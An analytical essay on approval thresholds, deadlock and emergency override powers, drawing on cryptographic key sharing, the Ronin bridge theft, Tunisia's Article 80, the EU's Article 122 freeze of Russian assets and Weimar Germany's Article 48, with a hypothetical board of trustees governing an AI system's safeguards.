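# Emergency Powers as a Way Out of Deadlocked Approval Rules

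## Approval thresholds, deadlock and emergency powers

Many organizations require several people to agree before anyone can act on an important decision. A company may want two signatures on a large payment, and a constitution usually demands more than a simple majority for its own amendment. Such rules make it hard for a small group to take over a decision, but they also let a small group block one that cannot wait. So the people who write approval rules often add an emergency power, which lets someone act without the usual approval when a war, a flood or a security breach makes that approval too slow or impossible to get. About 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain such a power, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014. A notorious example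 is Article 48 of Weimar Germany's constitution, under which the president could govern by decree. Computer engineers call the same idea break-glass access, an emergency login that skips the normal permissions and leaves a log.

In a hypothetical example, nine trustees control changes to the rules that determine what an AI system may do, who may alter its instructions, and which safeguards must stay on. Seven of the nine must approve a change.

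### Who can act and who can block

A k-of-n rule lets any k of n members approve an action, and k is its approval threshold. Most boards enforce such a rule by counting votes. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to enforce one with mathematics alone. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a curve of degree k − 1. Shamir hides the secret (the key to a safe, say) as the height at which such a curve crosses the vertical axis, and gives each member a different point on the curve. Any k members can pool their points, redraw the curve and read off the secret. Knowing only k − 1 points leaves every possible secret equally likely.

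The blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal prevents approval. If b of the n members refuse, the rest can still approve the proposal as long as n − b is at least k, so the blocking minority is n − k + 1. For the trustees it is 9 − 7 + 1 = 3. Two refusals leave seven trustees, enough to pass the change, but a third leaves only six. A trustee who is ill, has lost a key, or does not answer the phone has the same effect as one who votes no.

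Such a board can fail through capture or deadlock. Capture occurs when a group gains control of a decision that the approval rule is meant to stop it from making alone, as when an outsider bribes, threatens or hacks seven trustees. Deadlock occurs when no proposal can reach the approval threshold, for example because three trustees have vanished or refuse to approve anything. A single defeated proposal is not deadlock, since the rule is working when three trustees vote down a bad change.

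The threshold and the blocking minority always add up to n + 1, which is ten for the trustees. Raising the threshold by one therefore means that an attacker must win over one more trustee, but also that one fewer absence is enough to stop everything. For a rough estimate, suppose each trustee has a one-in-ten chance of falling under an attacker's control and, separately, a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable or refusing everything. Suppose also that each trustee's outcome is independent of the others'.

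| Approval threshold | Members needed for capture | Blocking minority | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 19 |
| 8 of 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 6 in 10 |

With a threshold of five of nine, the risks of capture and deadlock are equal. Shamir singled out this balance as a very robust way to guard a key, since the key can still be recovered after four of the nine pieces are lost and stays secret even if four more are stolen. Moving from five to seven makes capture about 300 times less likely and deadlock about 60 times more likely, which may be worthwhile if capture is the worse outcome. Moving from seven to nine reduces a risk of capture that was already remote, and deadlocks the board more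 than half the time.

The weak point in these odds is the assumption of independence. Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, had nine validators, computers that approve transactions, and any five could release money from its bridge to the Ethereum network. One company, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) reports that an attacker broke into Sky Mavis, gained control of those four and a fifth from an allied organization, and took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million worth of another digital currency. Although the threshold was five validators, compromising two organizations was enough to meet it. Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network, so in trying to avoid deadlock it had made capture easier. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight.

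The world's main association of academic cryptographers made the opposite mistake. It split the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, so that no two could collude (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). This meant that any one trustee could block the result. One accidentally lost a key, and nobody could ever read the tally. No chair or court could excuse the missing trustee, because the threshold was built into the cryptography. The association decided to rerun the election with a threshold of two out of three, which would allow two trustees to collude.

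Deadlock can be deliberate. In *The Federalist 22* (1787), Alexander Hamilton attacked the rule that nine of the thirteen American states had to consent to the most important resolutions. By the formula above, five states could block a resolution, whereas blocking one under a simple majority rule would have taken seven. Hamilton imagined a wartime ally who wanted to keep the United States from making peace, and noted that the ally would have fewer people to bribe under the stricter rule. He added that when something has to get done, a stubborn minority can force the majority to accept its terms. Hamilton was campaigning to replace that system of government and his wartime ally was hypothetical, but he was right that a higher threshold raises the number of votes someone would have to buy to pass a measure and lowers the number needed to block it.

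Real rules also differ in what they count. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states vote on laws, a proposal needs the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. If only states counted, blocking a proposal would take 13 of them. The population test would let a few large states block one, so the rules require at least four. *Qualified majority*, published by the Council, explains that an abstention counts as a vote against. Other bodies count only the members who take part. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a research program for the Cardano blockchain, says that a fixed threshold, such as 67 percent of the active representatives' voting weight, gives weak security when participation is low and causes gridlock when it is high. It leaves open whether a threshold that adapts to turnout would help, since an attacker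 might game it by keeping voters away. The trustees' rule requires seven votes out of all nine trustees. If it required seven-ninths of those attending, three trustees meeting alone could rewrite the rules.

Could a careful designer choose a threshold that makes emergency powers unnecessary? Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, treat the choice as a matter of minimizing expected loss. Their case is a person who guards bitcoin worth V with several keys. Let τ be the threshold as a share of the keys, p the chance that the owner can muster enough of them, and q the chance that a thief can. The owner loses everything if he cannot reach the threshold himself, and loses half the time if both he and the thief can, so the expected loss is V(1 − p) + ½Vpq. Both p and q fall as τ rises. Ray and Saraswathi assume that p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2, where a and b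 measure how sharply a higher threshold hurts the owner and the thief. The best threshold is then

τ* = √((b − a) / ab).

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 2.5, τ* is about 0.77, or seven keys in nine. At that threshold the owner still fails to reach his own money 30 percent of the time. That figure depends on curves chosen for convenience and is not an estimate for any real board. A more robust lesson is that the threshold with the lowest total loss can leave a sizable risk of deadlock, because a threshold low enough to remove that risk would let the thief in. Members who are easier to reach or harder to corrupt justify a higher threshold, but some risk of deadlock remains, and emergency powers are one way of dealing with it.

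### The five parts of an emergency override

An emergency override is a power to act without the ordinary approval once a stated condition holds, or once an authorized person declares that it does. Bjørnskov and Voigt list six questions that every emergency constitution must answer, at least implicitly. These reduce to five parts if the condition and the person who judges it are combined into one part, the trigger.

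A fire door with a delayed lock illustrates all five. Shops and airports fit these locks to some exits to hold the door shut for a few seconds, so that nobody can slip out unnoticed. The entries below follow the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Section 1010 Doors, Gates and Turnstiles (Fire Code)* (2020). The staff's part in relocking follows *Decoded* (2026), iDigHardware's trade column on building codes.

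| Part | What it settles | Delayed-exit door |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which condition unlocks the power, and who decides that it holds | Sprinklers or fire detectors go off, and the lock releases at once; or someone pushes the door, and it releases within 15 seconds |
| Holder | Who may use the power | Anyone inside |
| Permitted actions | What the holder may do | Leave the building |
| Duration | When the power ends | When someone relocks the door by hand |
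| Review | Who checks what happened | An alarm sounds at the door, and staff investigate before they relock it |

Anyone can trigger the exit, including a shoplifter, because a person who pushes the bar does not have to prove that there is a fire. The Minnesota code describes the countdown as irreversible, so a guard cannot cancel it. This is tolerable because pushing the bar only lets someone out and gives them no control over the building. Similarly, US workplace rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) require that employees be able to open an exit from the inside without keys or tools, but allow the door to stay locked from the outside.

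The rules for relocking the door took longer to get right. Until about 2000, some codes let the lock re-engage by itself after the door had opened and closed. Current codes require a person to rearm it. According to iDigHardware, this lets security staff find out what set the lock off and check that it is safe to rearm.

### Devices that resemble an override

Several other devices can also resolve a deadlock and are easily mistaken for emergency overrides. A tie-breaking vote, for example, is part of ordinary procedure. The vice president of the United States votes when the Senate splits evenly, whether or not there is an emergency. A tie-breaking vote would not help the trustees, who can fail to act on a vote of six to three.

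A default sets in advance what happens if nobody decides. If the trustees cannot agree on a change, the existing rules stay in force, and no one has to declare anything.

A standing delegation hands over a power for everyday use. The attacker in the Ronin theft got the fifth signature through one. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, Axie DAO, which ran the fifth validator, allowed the company to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but the permission had no expiry date and nobody withdrew it, so a temporary fix became a standing delegation. It still worked when the attacker used it the following March.

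A waiver excuses one case from one requirement. Under the Minnesota code, the authorities can approve a 30-second delay on a particular door, while the delay on every other door stays at 15 seconds.

Amending the approval rule changes the threshold for later decisions too. The cryptographers amended theirs when they moved from three of three to two of three, and Ronin did so when it moved from five to eight. An override should leave the threshold unchanged, so that after the emergency the ordinary body (the group whose approval counts in normal times, here the trustees under their seven-of-nine rule) decides as before. If the override's holder may also amend the approval rule, the effects of a single use can be permanent.

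### From deadlock to capture

Suppose the trustees try to reduce the risk of deadlock by adopting an override that lets any three of them act in an emergency. If those three can do everything that seven can, and no one else has to confirm the emergency, the board effectively has a 3-of-9 rule. On the odds used earlier, the chance of deadlock falls from 1 in 19 to 1 in 330,000, but the chance of capture rises from 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 19 because an attacker needs to win over only three trustees instead of seven.

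Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, find the same difficulty in blockchains. Many blockchains have emergency powers to freeze accounts or halt trading, but a power to intervene can itself be attacked or abused. Most of the powers in the study stop something, which protects against theft but makes the system less able to keep running. A deadlocked board often needs a power to get something done instead, and that kind of power is worth more to an attacker.

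If the three trustees are to hold less than the full power of the seven, the override must have a trigger they cannot activate at will, a short list of permitted actions, an end date, and a review by people they do not control. Each of these restrictions can also make the override useless in a real emergency, which leaves open whether an override can resolve deadlock without also enabling capture.

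## When deadlock is treated as an emergency

Deadlock and emergency are easy to confuse because both leave people without a decision they want. A group is deadlocked when no option can get enough votes, whereas an emergency exists when something bad will happen unless somebody acts before the ordinary approval can arrive. Either can occur without the other. If the nine trustees cannot agree on whether their AI system may give medical advice, they are deadlocked, but the old rules still apply and nobody is worse off than the day before. There is an emergency without deadlock if the system starts leaking patient records and seven trustees approve a repair within the hour.

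A single defeated proposal is not a deadlock, but a justified refusal feels much like paralysis to six trustees who have just been blocked by three. The vote count is the same whether the three objected on principle, were bribed or were holding out for a favor. An override available whenever the board fails to agree will therefore let the majority bypass the justified refusals that the rule was written to protect.

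There is a good case for treating a deadlock as an emergency only when failing to decide can be as drastic as any decision, because the existing arrangement will expire or the harm is growing by the day. Usually the existing arrangement continues during a deadlock, and the board misses only an improvement it might have made.

### How an override lowers the threshold

The argument against emergency overrides is short. It uses an action's attack threshold, which is the smallest number of people an attacker must win over to get the action taken.

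1. An override is useful only if it is easier to use than ordinary approval.
2. Somebody must judge whether the trigger condition holds.
3. Whoever can obtain that judgment can use the override, whether or not there is an emergency.
4. Every action that the override permits is therefore available at the lower price.

The first premise is close to a truism, though an override can be easier without needing fewer people. It can also be faster, or rely on different people who are easier to reach. The second premise also covers automatic triggers, such as a smoke detector or a timer, because they only shift the decision to whoever can set them off, like the shoplifter who leans on the fire door.

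The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and how well that premise supports it depends on what triggers the emergency power. The trustees can trigger a deadlock power simply by voting no, whereas to invoke a flood power when there is no flood, they would have to persuade others that the river has risen.

Suppose the trustees' charter lets any five trustees settle a matter if no proposal on it has passed for 30 days. Five trustees want to remove a safeguard, and the other four oppose removing it. The ordinary rule requires seven votes. For 30 days the five vote down every compromise, including ones that would give them most of what they want. Then they declare a deadlock and remove the safeguard by five votes to four. The five caused the deadlock, but they didn't lie about it. An inspector can expose a false report of fire by checking for smoke, but one who examines this deadlock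 will find that it is real.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. A group that wants to use a deadlock power on its own must be large enough to block ordinary approval, which takes n − k + 1 members, and large enough to meet the emergency threshold, e. The smallest sufficient group is the larger of those two numbers:

max(e, n − k + 1).

For the trustees, this is max(5, 3) = 5, so their odds of capture and of deadlock become those of a plain 5-of-9 rule. Writing that rule into their charter would have given them the same odds without the 30-day wait.

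Lowering the emergency threshold below the blocking minority does not by itself reduce the number of trustees an attacker needs. If any two trustees could act in a deadlock, an attacker would still need three, because two cannot create a deadlock by themselves. But two can exploit a deadlock that others have helped create. With one trustee in the hospital, two attackers can block everything by refusing to approve it, then use the emergency power. If the number of missing members is a, the group needed shrinks to max(e, n − k + 1 − a).

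The formula also implies that a board is at risk only when its ordinary threshold is above a simple majority. On a nine-member board that decides by simple majority, it takes five members to block a proposal and five to pass one, so a group that could manufacture a deadlock could already have passed its proposal. The risk is greatest under unanimity, which is also where boards most want a way out of deadlock. Under that rule, any one member can create a deadlock, so the emergency threshold alone determines how many members are needed to force a proposal through.

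Defenders of emergency powers can reply that a group can punish abuse afterward, have someone independent judge whether there is an emergency, or permit only a narrow set of actions. Each of these safeguards has been tried on a larger scale than a group of nine trustees.

### Punishing abuse afterward

Punishment deters abuse if someone still has the authority to punish, the penalty outweighs the gain, and the damage can be repaired. Capture tends to undermine all three conditions. For example, five trustees who fear a review can use their new power to abolish it.

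From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament and void everything it had passed. Foreign powers paid deputies to do so, and no session passed any laws between 1736 and the death of King Augustus III in 1763. Nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a league sworn to a declared purpose, because a parliament that met under a confederation decided by majority vote. No court or other outside body had to confirm that the country was in danger.

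In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to take large parts of Poland and demanded that its parliament consent. Under the ordinary rule, a single deputy could have blocked consent. Shortly before the session of 1773 opened, a group of deputies led by Adam Poniński, whom Russia was paying, signed an act of confederation. Tadeusz Rejtan, a deputy who disputed the act's validity, is remembered for lying down in a doorway to keep the others from leaving the chamber. That September the majority ratified the loss of nearly a third of the country's territory.

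With three armies, the neighbors could probably have kept the land without anyone's signature, but the confederation gave them a lawful-looking consent that the veto would have denied them. Russia had also pressured an earlier confederated parliament, in 1768, into writing the single-member veto into laws meant to be permanent. A foreign power could then keep Poland deadlocked by bribing one deputy, and still get a decision when it wanted one by assembling a confederation.

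In 1790, 17 years after the partition, a parliamentary court convicted Poniński of treason and banished him. The conviction did not restore any of the lost territory.

In Poland, the override made reform easier as well as partition. The parliament that tried Poniński was itself confederated, and in 1791 it used majority voting to adopt a constitution that abolished both the veto and confederations. Under the ordinary rule, one bribed deputy could have stopped it. The reform did not last, because a new confederation backed by a Russian army overturned the constitution the next year. When the ordinary rule is as bad as Poland's was, an easier route may be worth its risks, although it is better used to replace the rule.

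### Having someone independent judge the trigger

If an independent arbiter must confirm the emergency, an attacker needs the arbiter as well as five trustees. But if the arbiter only has to decide whether the board is deadlocked, even an honest arbiter will say yes when those five trustees have caused the deadlock on purpose. To prevent this, the charter would have to make the arbiter decide what harm will occur, and by what date, if the board does nothing. It could also have the arbiter check whether the people invoking the power turned down offers that would have prevented the harm. These questions are harder to judge, but the five trustees can't determine the answers by voting no.

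The arbiter must also exist. Article 80 of Tunisia's 2014 constitution let the president take exceptional measures when an imminent danger to the country hampered the normal working of the state. The president first had to consult the prime minister and the speaker of parliament, and could not dissolve parliament, which was to stay in session throughout. After 30 days, the speaker or any 30 members could ask the constitutional court whether the circumstances were still exceptional, and the court had 15 days to answer.

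Tunisia never formed that court. Parliament was to choose four of the court's twelve judges by a two-thirds vote, 145 of 217 members, but in years of trying it elected only one. In the spring of 2021 it voted to lower the requirement to three-fifths. President Kais Saied refused to sign the change, arguing that the constitution's deadline for creating the court had long passed.

By then the government was barely functioning. In January parliament had approved new ministers, but Saied had declined to swear some of them in. On July 25, 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19 and after a day of protests, he invoked Article 80, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, which was supposed to remain in session. In August he extended the measures indefinitely, and in September he began to rule by decree. He dissolved parliament in March 2022, after its members had met online to vote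 against the measures. That July, a referendum approved a new constitution that he had drafted.

Saied was only partly responsible for the deadlock he cited. The parties had failed to agree on judges for years before he took office, but he blocked the law that might have produced a court in time to check him. The public health emergency was real, and many Tunisians welcomed what he did. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled against the measures in September 2022 and ordered Tunisia to return to constitutional democracy and set up the missing court, but by then the new constitution was in force. Where the ordinary body survives, it can act much sooner, as South Korea's parliament did when it voted down martial law within hours in December 2024.

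Tunisia's drafters required a high approval threshold for constitutional court judges so that no single party could pack the court. The threshold produced a deadlock that left the country without the court, and so without the main limit on the president's emergency power. The drafters could have avoided this by allowing exceptional measures only once the court existed, or by making the measures lapse after 30 days unless a court upheld them. But a president facing an invasion before the court existed would then have had no emergency power, or would have lost it after 30 days, which may be why the drafters did neither.

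### Keeping the permitted actions narrow

Narrowing the power does not refute the argument. The permitted actions can still be taken with fewer votes, though there are fewer such actions and they may be worth less to an attacker. It is also hard to tell which actions are truly narrow. Suppose that in a deadlock five trustees may use only the seemingly routine power to replace a colleague who cannot be reached. If they replace two absent colleagues with allies, they have the seven votes needed to change anything.

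The European Union provided a large test in December 2025. In 2022 it had frozen the European assets of Russia's central bank, worth up to €210 billion according to Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025). Most of the money sat with Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze was a foreign policy sanction, and Kreilinger explains in *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) that all 27 member states had to agree to renew it every six months. Hungary had threatened to refuse. A deadlock under a unanimity rule normally leaves the existing arrangement in place, but here a single refusal would have ended the freeze and let Russia take its money home.

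On December 12 the Council moved the freeze to a different legal basis. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council take "measures appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament has no vote. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the measure, but it passed. The Commission had issued its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on emergency measures* (2025) only nine days earlier and, citing urgency, had held no consultation and prepared no impact assessment.

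Under unanimity, any one of the 27 states can block a decision, so the emergency threshold determines how many states are needed in the formula. What had taken 27 states now took as few as 15, plus the Commission. The majority had not manufactured a deadlock, because the two dissenting governments really did object. But no deadlock had happened yet. Every renewal until then had gone through, and the Council was acting against a veto it expected.

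Article 122 does not mention deadlock, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, came close to publicly treating deadlock as the trigger for using it. Three days after the vote, he argued for a further step, a loan to Ukraine based on the frozen assets. Kreilinger quotes him as saying that the alternatives needed a unanimity that was out of reach, which left the EU "with only this instrument, which we can decide on by qualified majority". That is a reason for wanting the easier procedure, and it would apply to any proposal that one member state opposed.

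#### The case for and against the freeze

The official justification was economic. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) says that growth in the median member state in 2022–2023 was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast made before the war's effects were clear, and that shielding households and firms from energy prices cost more than €365 billion. It also lists recent airspace violations in nine member states. The Council reasoned that if Russia recovered its reserves, it would spend them on the war and on sabotage inside the EU, further harming the European economy. The Commission added that no other treaty provision allows the Council to protect the economy in a crisis, and that the new measure would run alongside the old sanctions because the two have different aims.

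Leichsenring and Popp do not believe that the two bans have different aims. They point out that the new ban is virtually identical in wording and substance to the one already in the sanctions, and they find it hard to see how the same freeze could be foreign policy in one law and economic policy in another. EU treaty law separates the two fields so that nobody can avoid the unanimity rule in foreign policy by choosing another legal basis, and a measure's main purpose determines its legal basis. On their reading, the main purpose here was to get around Hungary and Slovakia. They sympathize with the governments that did this and see no realistic alternative, but still conclude that the regulation violates the treaties.

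A reader, Bruno Immanuel Striebel, objected in a comment that the EU's top court has not yet interpreted the current separating clause and has allowed laws with foreign policy aims to be based on other parts of the treaties. Leichsenring accepted both points but replied that the test is still a law's predominant purpose.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about purpose. If a threat to security counts as an economic difficulty because insecurity is bad for growth, then nearly any foreign policy dispute can meet the trigger, and the trigger would do little to limit the use of emergency powers. The defenders have a better case that there was an emergency than most people who complain of deadlock. The status quo was about to depend on one government's consent, and no later vote could have brought the money back once it had gone to Moscow.

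The permitted action was also fairly narrow. The Commission had proposed banning transfers of the assets and requiring the depositories to invest the accumulated cash in a loan to Ukraine. The Council adopted only the ban. Belgium, which stood to bear much of the legal risk, opposed using the assets for a loan. Together with Italy, Bulgaria and Malta, it reportedly put on record that the use of Article 122 should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. The EU ended up borrowing €90 billion for Ukraine against its own budget, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Courageous or Naïve about the Reparations Loan for Ukraine?* (2026) notes that it did so under more conventional articles of the treaty. The wording of Article 122 does not clearly distinguish holding the money from lending it out, so the limit held because enough governments resisted.

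The regulation describes the ban as temporary but sets no end date. Leichsenring observes that five earlier Article 122 regulations adopted in response to the war all had time limits. This ban ends when Russia has stopped its war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the matter by December 31, 2026, and every 12 months after that. To wind the freeze down, the Council has to amend the regulation, which requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority. A single state could once have ended the freeze, but now 13 states can keep it going even if the other 14 want to end it.

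Just Security's *The EU Discovers Emergency Powers* argues that an emergency measure of doubtful legality can be "unlawful but justified" if the emergency is real and the measure has broad consensus, protects especially vulnerable groups, and is limited in time. It finds that the loan against the EU's own budget easily meets this test, but that a loan against the Russian assets would have been hard to justify, partly because a sizable minority of states opposed it. By the same test, the freeze does well on consensus, with 25 of 27 states in favour, but poorly on time limits.

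Requiring broad consensus is a useful response to manufactured deadlock, because 25 states out of 27 can claim such consensus but five trustees out of nine cannot. However, the requirement is in effect a high emergency threshold, which helps only when there are few holdouts.

Just Security also counts 22 uses of Article 122 since 2009, 17 of them after 2020. Kreilinger counts fewer, with five in the twelve years to 2022 and eight since, but also finds an increase. The treaty text did not change in that period, but governments found that Article 122 was an easier route and began using it more often.

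#### What the courts have done so far

Russia's central bank has challenged the regulation before the EU's General Court in Case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). It argues, among other things, that the regulation was adopted by majority vote when foreign policy requires unanimity. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2026) that the Commission was "fully confident" the regulation was legal. Hungary has brought its own action for annulment (Council of the European Union, *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26*, 2026). Leichsenring and Popp rate Russia's chances as very low and consider a suit by an outvoted member state the more serious threat.

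Neither case is known to have produced a ruling on the regulation. In October 2026 the court let 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief join the central bank's case, as РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) reports. Hungary lost a related case the month before, but that case concerned a 2024 decision to spend profits from the frozen assets on military aid, according to Euractiv's *Avoirs russes gelés*. The court held that it had no jurisdiction over that decision.

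Other Article 122 measures give an idea of how long a ruling can take. In October 2022 the Council used the article to impose a temporary levy on the windfall profits of energy companies. Belgium's constitutional court later asked the EU's top court whether the article was a valid basis for the levy, according to the official notice carried by Infor.pl (2024). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearings* (2026) lists the oral argument for June 9, 2026, more than three and a half years after the levy was adopted. Some challenges are dropped before that stage, as when Poland sued over one of the 2022 energy measures and then withdrew. Judicial review this slow can correct the law for future cases and perhaps compensate someone, but it comes too late to deter a government that needs a result within days.

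### A power built for deadlock

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, contains an emergency power designed for legislative deadlock and nothing else. Its drafters remembered Weimar Germany's Article 48, and they also remembered parliaments whose majorities could agree on bringing down a government but not on forming one. Article 81 is meant for that situation. It works in steps:

1. The chancellor asks the Bundestag, the lower house, for a vote of confidence and loses, but the Bundestag is not dissolved.
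2. The Bundestag rejects a bill that the government has declared urgent.
3. The government asks the federal president to declare a legislative emergency for that bill. The president may refuse, and needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments.
4. The bill goes back to the Bundestag. If the Bundestag rejects it again, passes it in a form the government cannot accept, or fails to pass it within four weeks, the bill becomes law as far as the Bundesrat consents to it.

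For six months after the first declaration, the government can put other rejected bills through the same procedure. After that, the same chancellor cannot obtain another declaration. No law made this way may amend, repeal or suspend any part of the Basic Law.

A rejected bill is therefore not enough to invoke the emergency procedure. A Bundestag majority that dislikes the government's program can elect a new chancellor at any time, which ends the old chancellor's emergency powers. The procedure works only when the majority will neither support the government nor replace it. This distinguishes a parliament that has rejected a proposal from one that can no longer decide, about as well as a rule can.

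A chancellor could manufacture part of the deadlock. Helmut Kohl in 1982 and Gerhard Schröder in 2005 each lost a confidence vote on purpose to bring about early elections. A chancellor could do the same and then propose bills that the Bundestag is bound to reject, but the president and the Bundesrat would still have to agree. The formula max(e, n − k + 1) assumes that the people who create the deadlock may then act on it. Article 81 breaks that assumption by replacing the missing votes with the consent of a different body. A comparable rule for the trustees would let five of them act in a deadlock only if a separate panel, which they do not appoint, approved each decision.

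Article 81 cannot end the deadlock if the Bundesrat also opposes the government. Another drawback is that, with the Bundesrat's support, a government that most of the Bundestag rejects can legislate for six months. No German government has ever used the procedure, so nobody knows how well its limits would work in a crisis.

The ban on constitutional change also protects only the rules that are in the constitution. Ordinary law sets most of Germany's voting system, and a government could try to rewrite that law through Article 81 if the Bundesrat agreed. Until December 2024, the same was true of the number of judges on the Federal Constitutional Court and the length of their terms. Both chambers moved those rules into the Basic Law that month because they worried about what a hostile majority might do to the court. An emergency law cannot change them there.

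## Weimar Germany's Article 48

Germany's first democracy, the Weimar Republic, lasted from 1919 to 1933. Article 48 of its constitution let the president act without parliament when public order was in danger. Presidents used it in the early years to fight armed revolts, later to impose budgets that parliament had rejected, and in February 1933 to suspend civil liberties for Adolf Hitler's government. Less than a month later, parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws, and it did so by the ordinary two-thirds procedure for changing the constitution.

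### What the president could do

The drafters wanted a president strong enough to oppose parliament. Voters elected him directly to a seven-year term, and the Deutsches Historisches Museum describes the office as a "substitute emperor" and a deliberate counterweight to the Reichstag, the elected lower house.

Article 48 applied when "the public safety and peace are seriously disturbed or threatened", in the Constitute Project's English translation (1919). The president judged for himself whether this condition was met. He could then take "the necessary measures", call in the army, and suspend seven articles of the constitution in whole or in part. Those articles protected personal liberty, the home, private letters and phone calls, free speech, assembly, association and property. A separate paragraph let him use troops to make a state government carry out its duties under national law.

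The president needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister for any emergency measure, and he had to inform the Reichstag immediately. He had to revoke the measure if a simple majority of the Reichstag demanded it. Under the article's last sentence, a statute was to "provide the details".

The Reichstag never passed that statute, so no law settled how serious a disturbance had to be, whether "measures" included making laws, or when a measure had to end. In 1926 President Paul von Hindenburg objected to a draft that would have limited his powers. According to the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand*, an index to parliamentary debates, the Reichstag adopted a resolution on the missing statute along with the 1930 budget, but no statute followed.

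The lack of an end date had effects long before Hitler. According to the same index, a decree of March 1921 creating special courts remained law until August 1928. In March 1931 Hindenburg was still repealing emergency decrees from 1923, including one on small coins.

### How Article 25 weakened the Reichstag's check

Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag, "but only once upon the same ground". An election had to follow within 60 days, and the new Reichstag had up to 30 days after that to meet. The country could therefore go up to 90 days without a sitting Reichstag to demand that he revoke emergency measures. A standing committee watched over parliament's rights in the meantime, but it had only the powers of an investigating committee.

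If the Reichstag demanded that a decree be revoked, the president could comply, dissolve the Reichstag, and issue much the same decree again. He could dissolve it "only once upon the same ground," but this limit hardly constrained him because each new decree could supply a new ground.

The chancellor's signature was also a weak check, because the president appointed and dismissed the chancellor. The Reichstag could force a chancellor to resign by withdrawing its confidence, but the president could then appoint a similar replacement.

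With a two-thirds vote, the Reichstag could call a referendum on removing the president. If the voters kept him, he counted as re-elected and the Reichstag was dissolved. Deputies could also accuse him before the High Court of breaking the constitution, but this required the signatures of at least 100 of them and the same majority as a constitutional amendment. Both routes were much harder than annulling a decree, which took only a simple majority, and a president could block even that by dissolving the Reichstag.

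### Ebert's emergencies, 1919 to 1925

The drafters expected presidents to use Article 48 only in the rarest cases, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Caricature of Heinrich Brüning* (1930). But Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents on Hitler's Enabling Act, counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923. In those years parliament also passed six enabling acts, which temporarily let the cabinet legislate. Morsey thinks these decrees and acts accustomed Germans to government without the Reichstag.

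The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, faced real emergencies. In 1923 French and Belgian troops were occupying the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and prices were doubling within days. That October, Ebert sent the army into Saxony and Thuringia, where Communists had joined the state governments while their party prepared an uprising. In November, on the night of Hitler's failed putsch in Munich, Ebert gave General Hans von Seeckt, the head of the army, executive power over the whole country. Seeckt handed it back early the next year.

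Ebert usually acted in agreement with the cabinet and the parties in parliament, but he also interpreted the conditions for invoking Article 48 loosely. In November 1923 he used it to authorize coins worth a few pfennigs and to regulate health insurance funds' sickness benefits. In September and November 1924, well after the inflation had ended, he used it to cut taxes.

Ebert also set a precedent for dissolving the Reichstag to protect decrees. In March 1924 the Reichstag wanted to change decrees that the cabinet had made under the enabling acts and regarded as vital. The cabinet could not find a majority to keep them unchanged, so Ebert dissolved the Reichstag. He died in office in February 1925, and voters replaced him with Hindenburg, a retired field marshal with little sympathy for parliamentary government.

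### The rejected budget of July 1930

The last government with a parliamentary majority fell apart in March 1930. Its parties held about 300 of the Reichstag's 491 seats, but the Social Democrats and the business-friendly German People's Party could no longer agree on unemployment insurance. Hindenburg and his advisers had hoped for a government that excluded the Social Democrats and depended on him. Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor.

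Brüning announced at the outset that he would use Article 48 if the Reichstag did not support his program (German History in Documents and Images, *The Brüning Cabinet*). Deputies therefore knew before voting that their refusal would not settle the matter. A bill to cover the budget deficit, partly through higher taxes, tested this threat. The votes in this timeline come from Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930*.

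- **July 16:** The Reichstag rejected the bill by 256 votes to 193. Hindenburg put a modified version into force under Article 48.
- **July 18:** The Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Brüning had Hindenburg dissolve it at once.
- **July 26:** Hindenburg issued a new decree with largely the same measures and added the budget itself.
- **September 14:** Germany elected a new Reichstag.
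- **October 13:** The new Reichstag met, 87 days after the dissolution.

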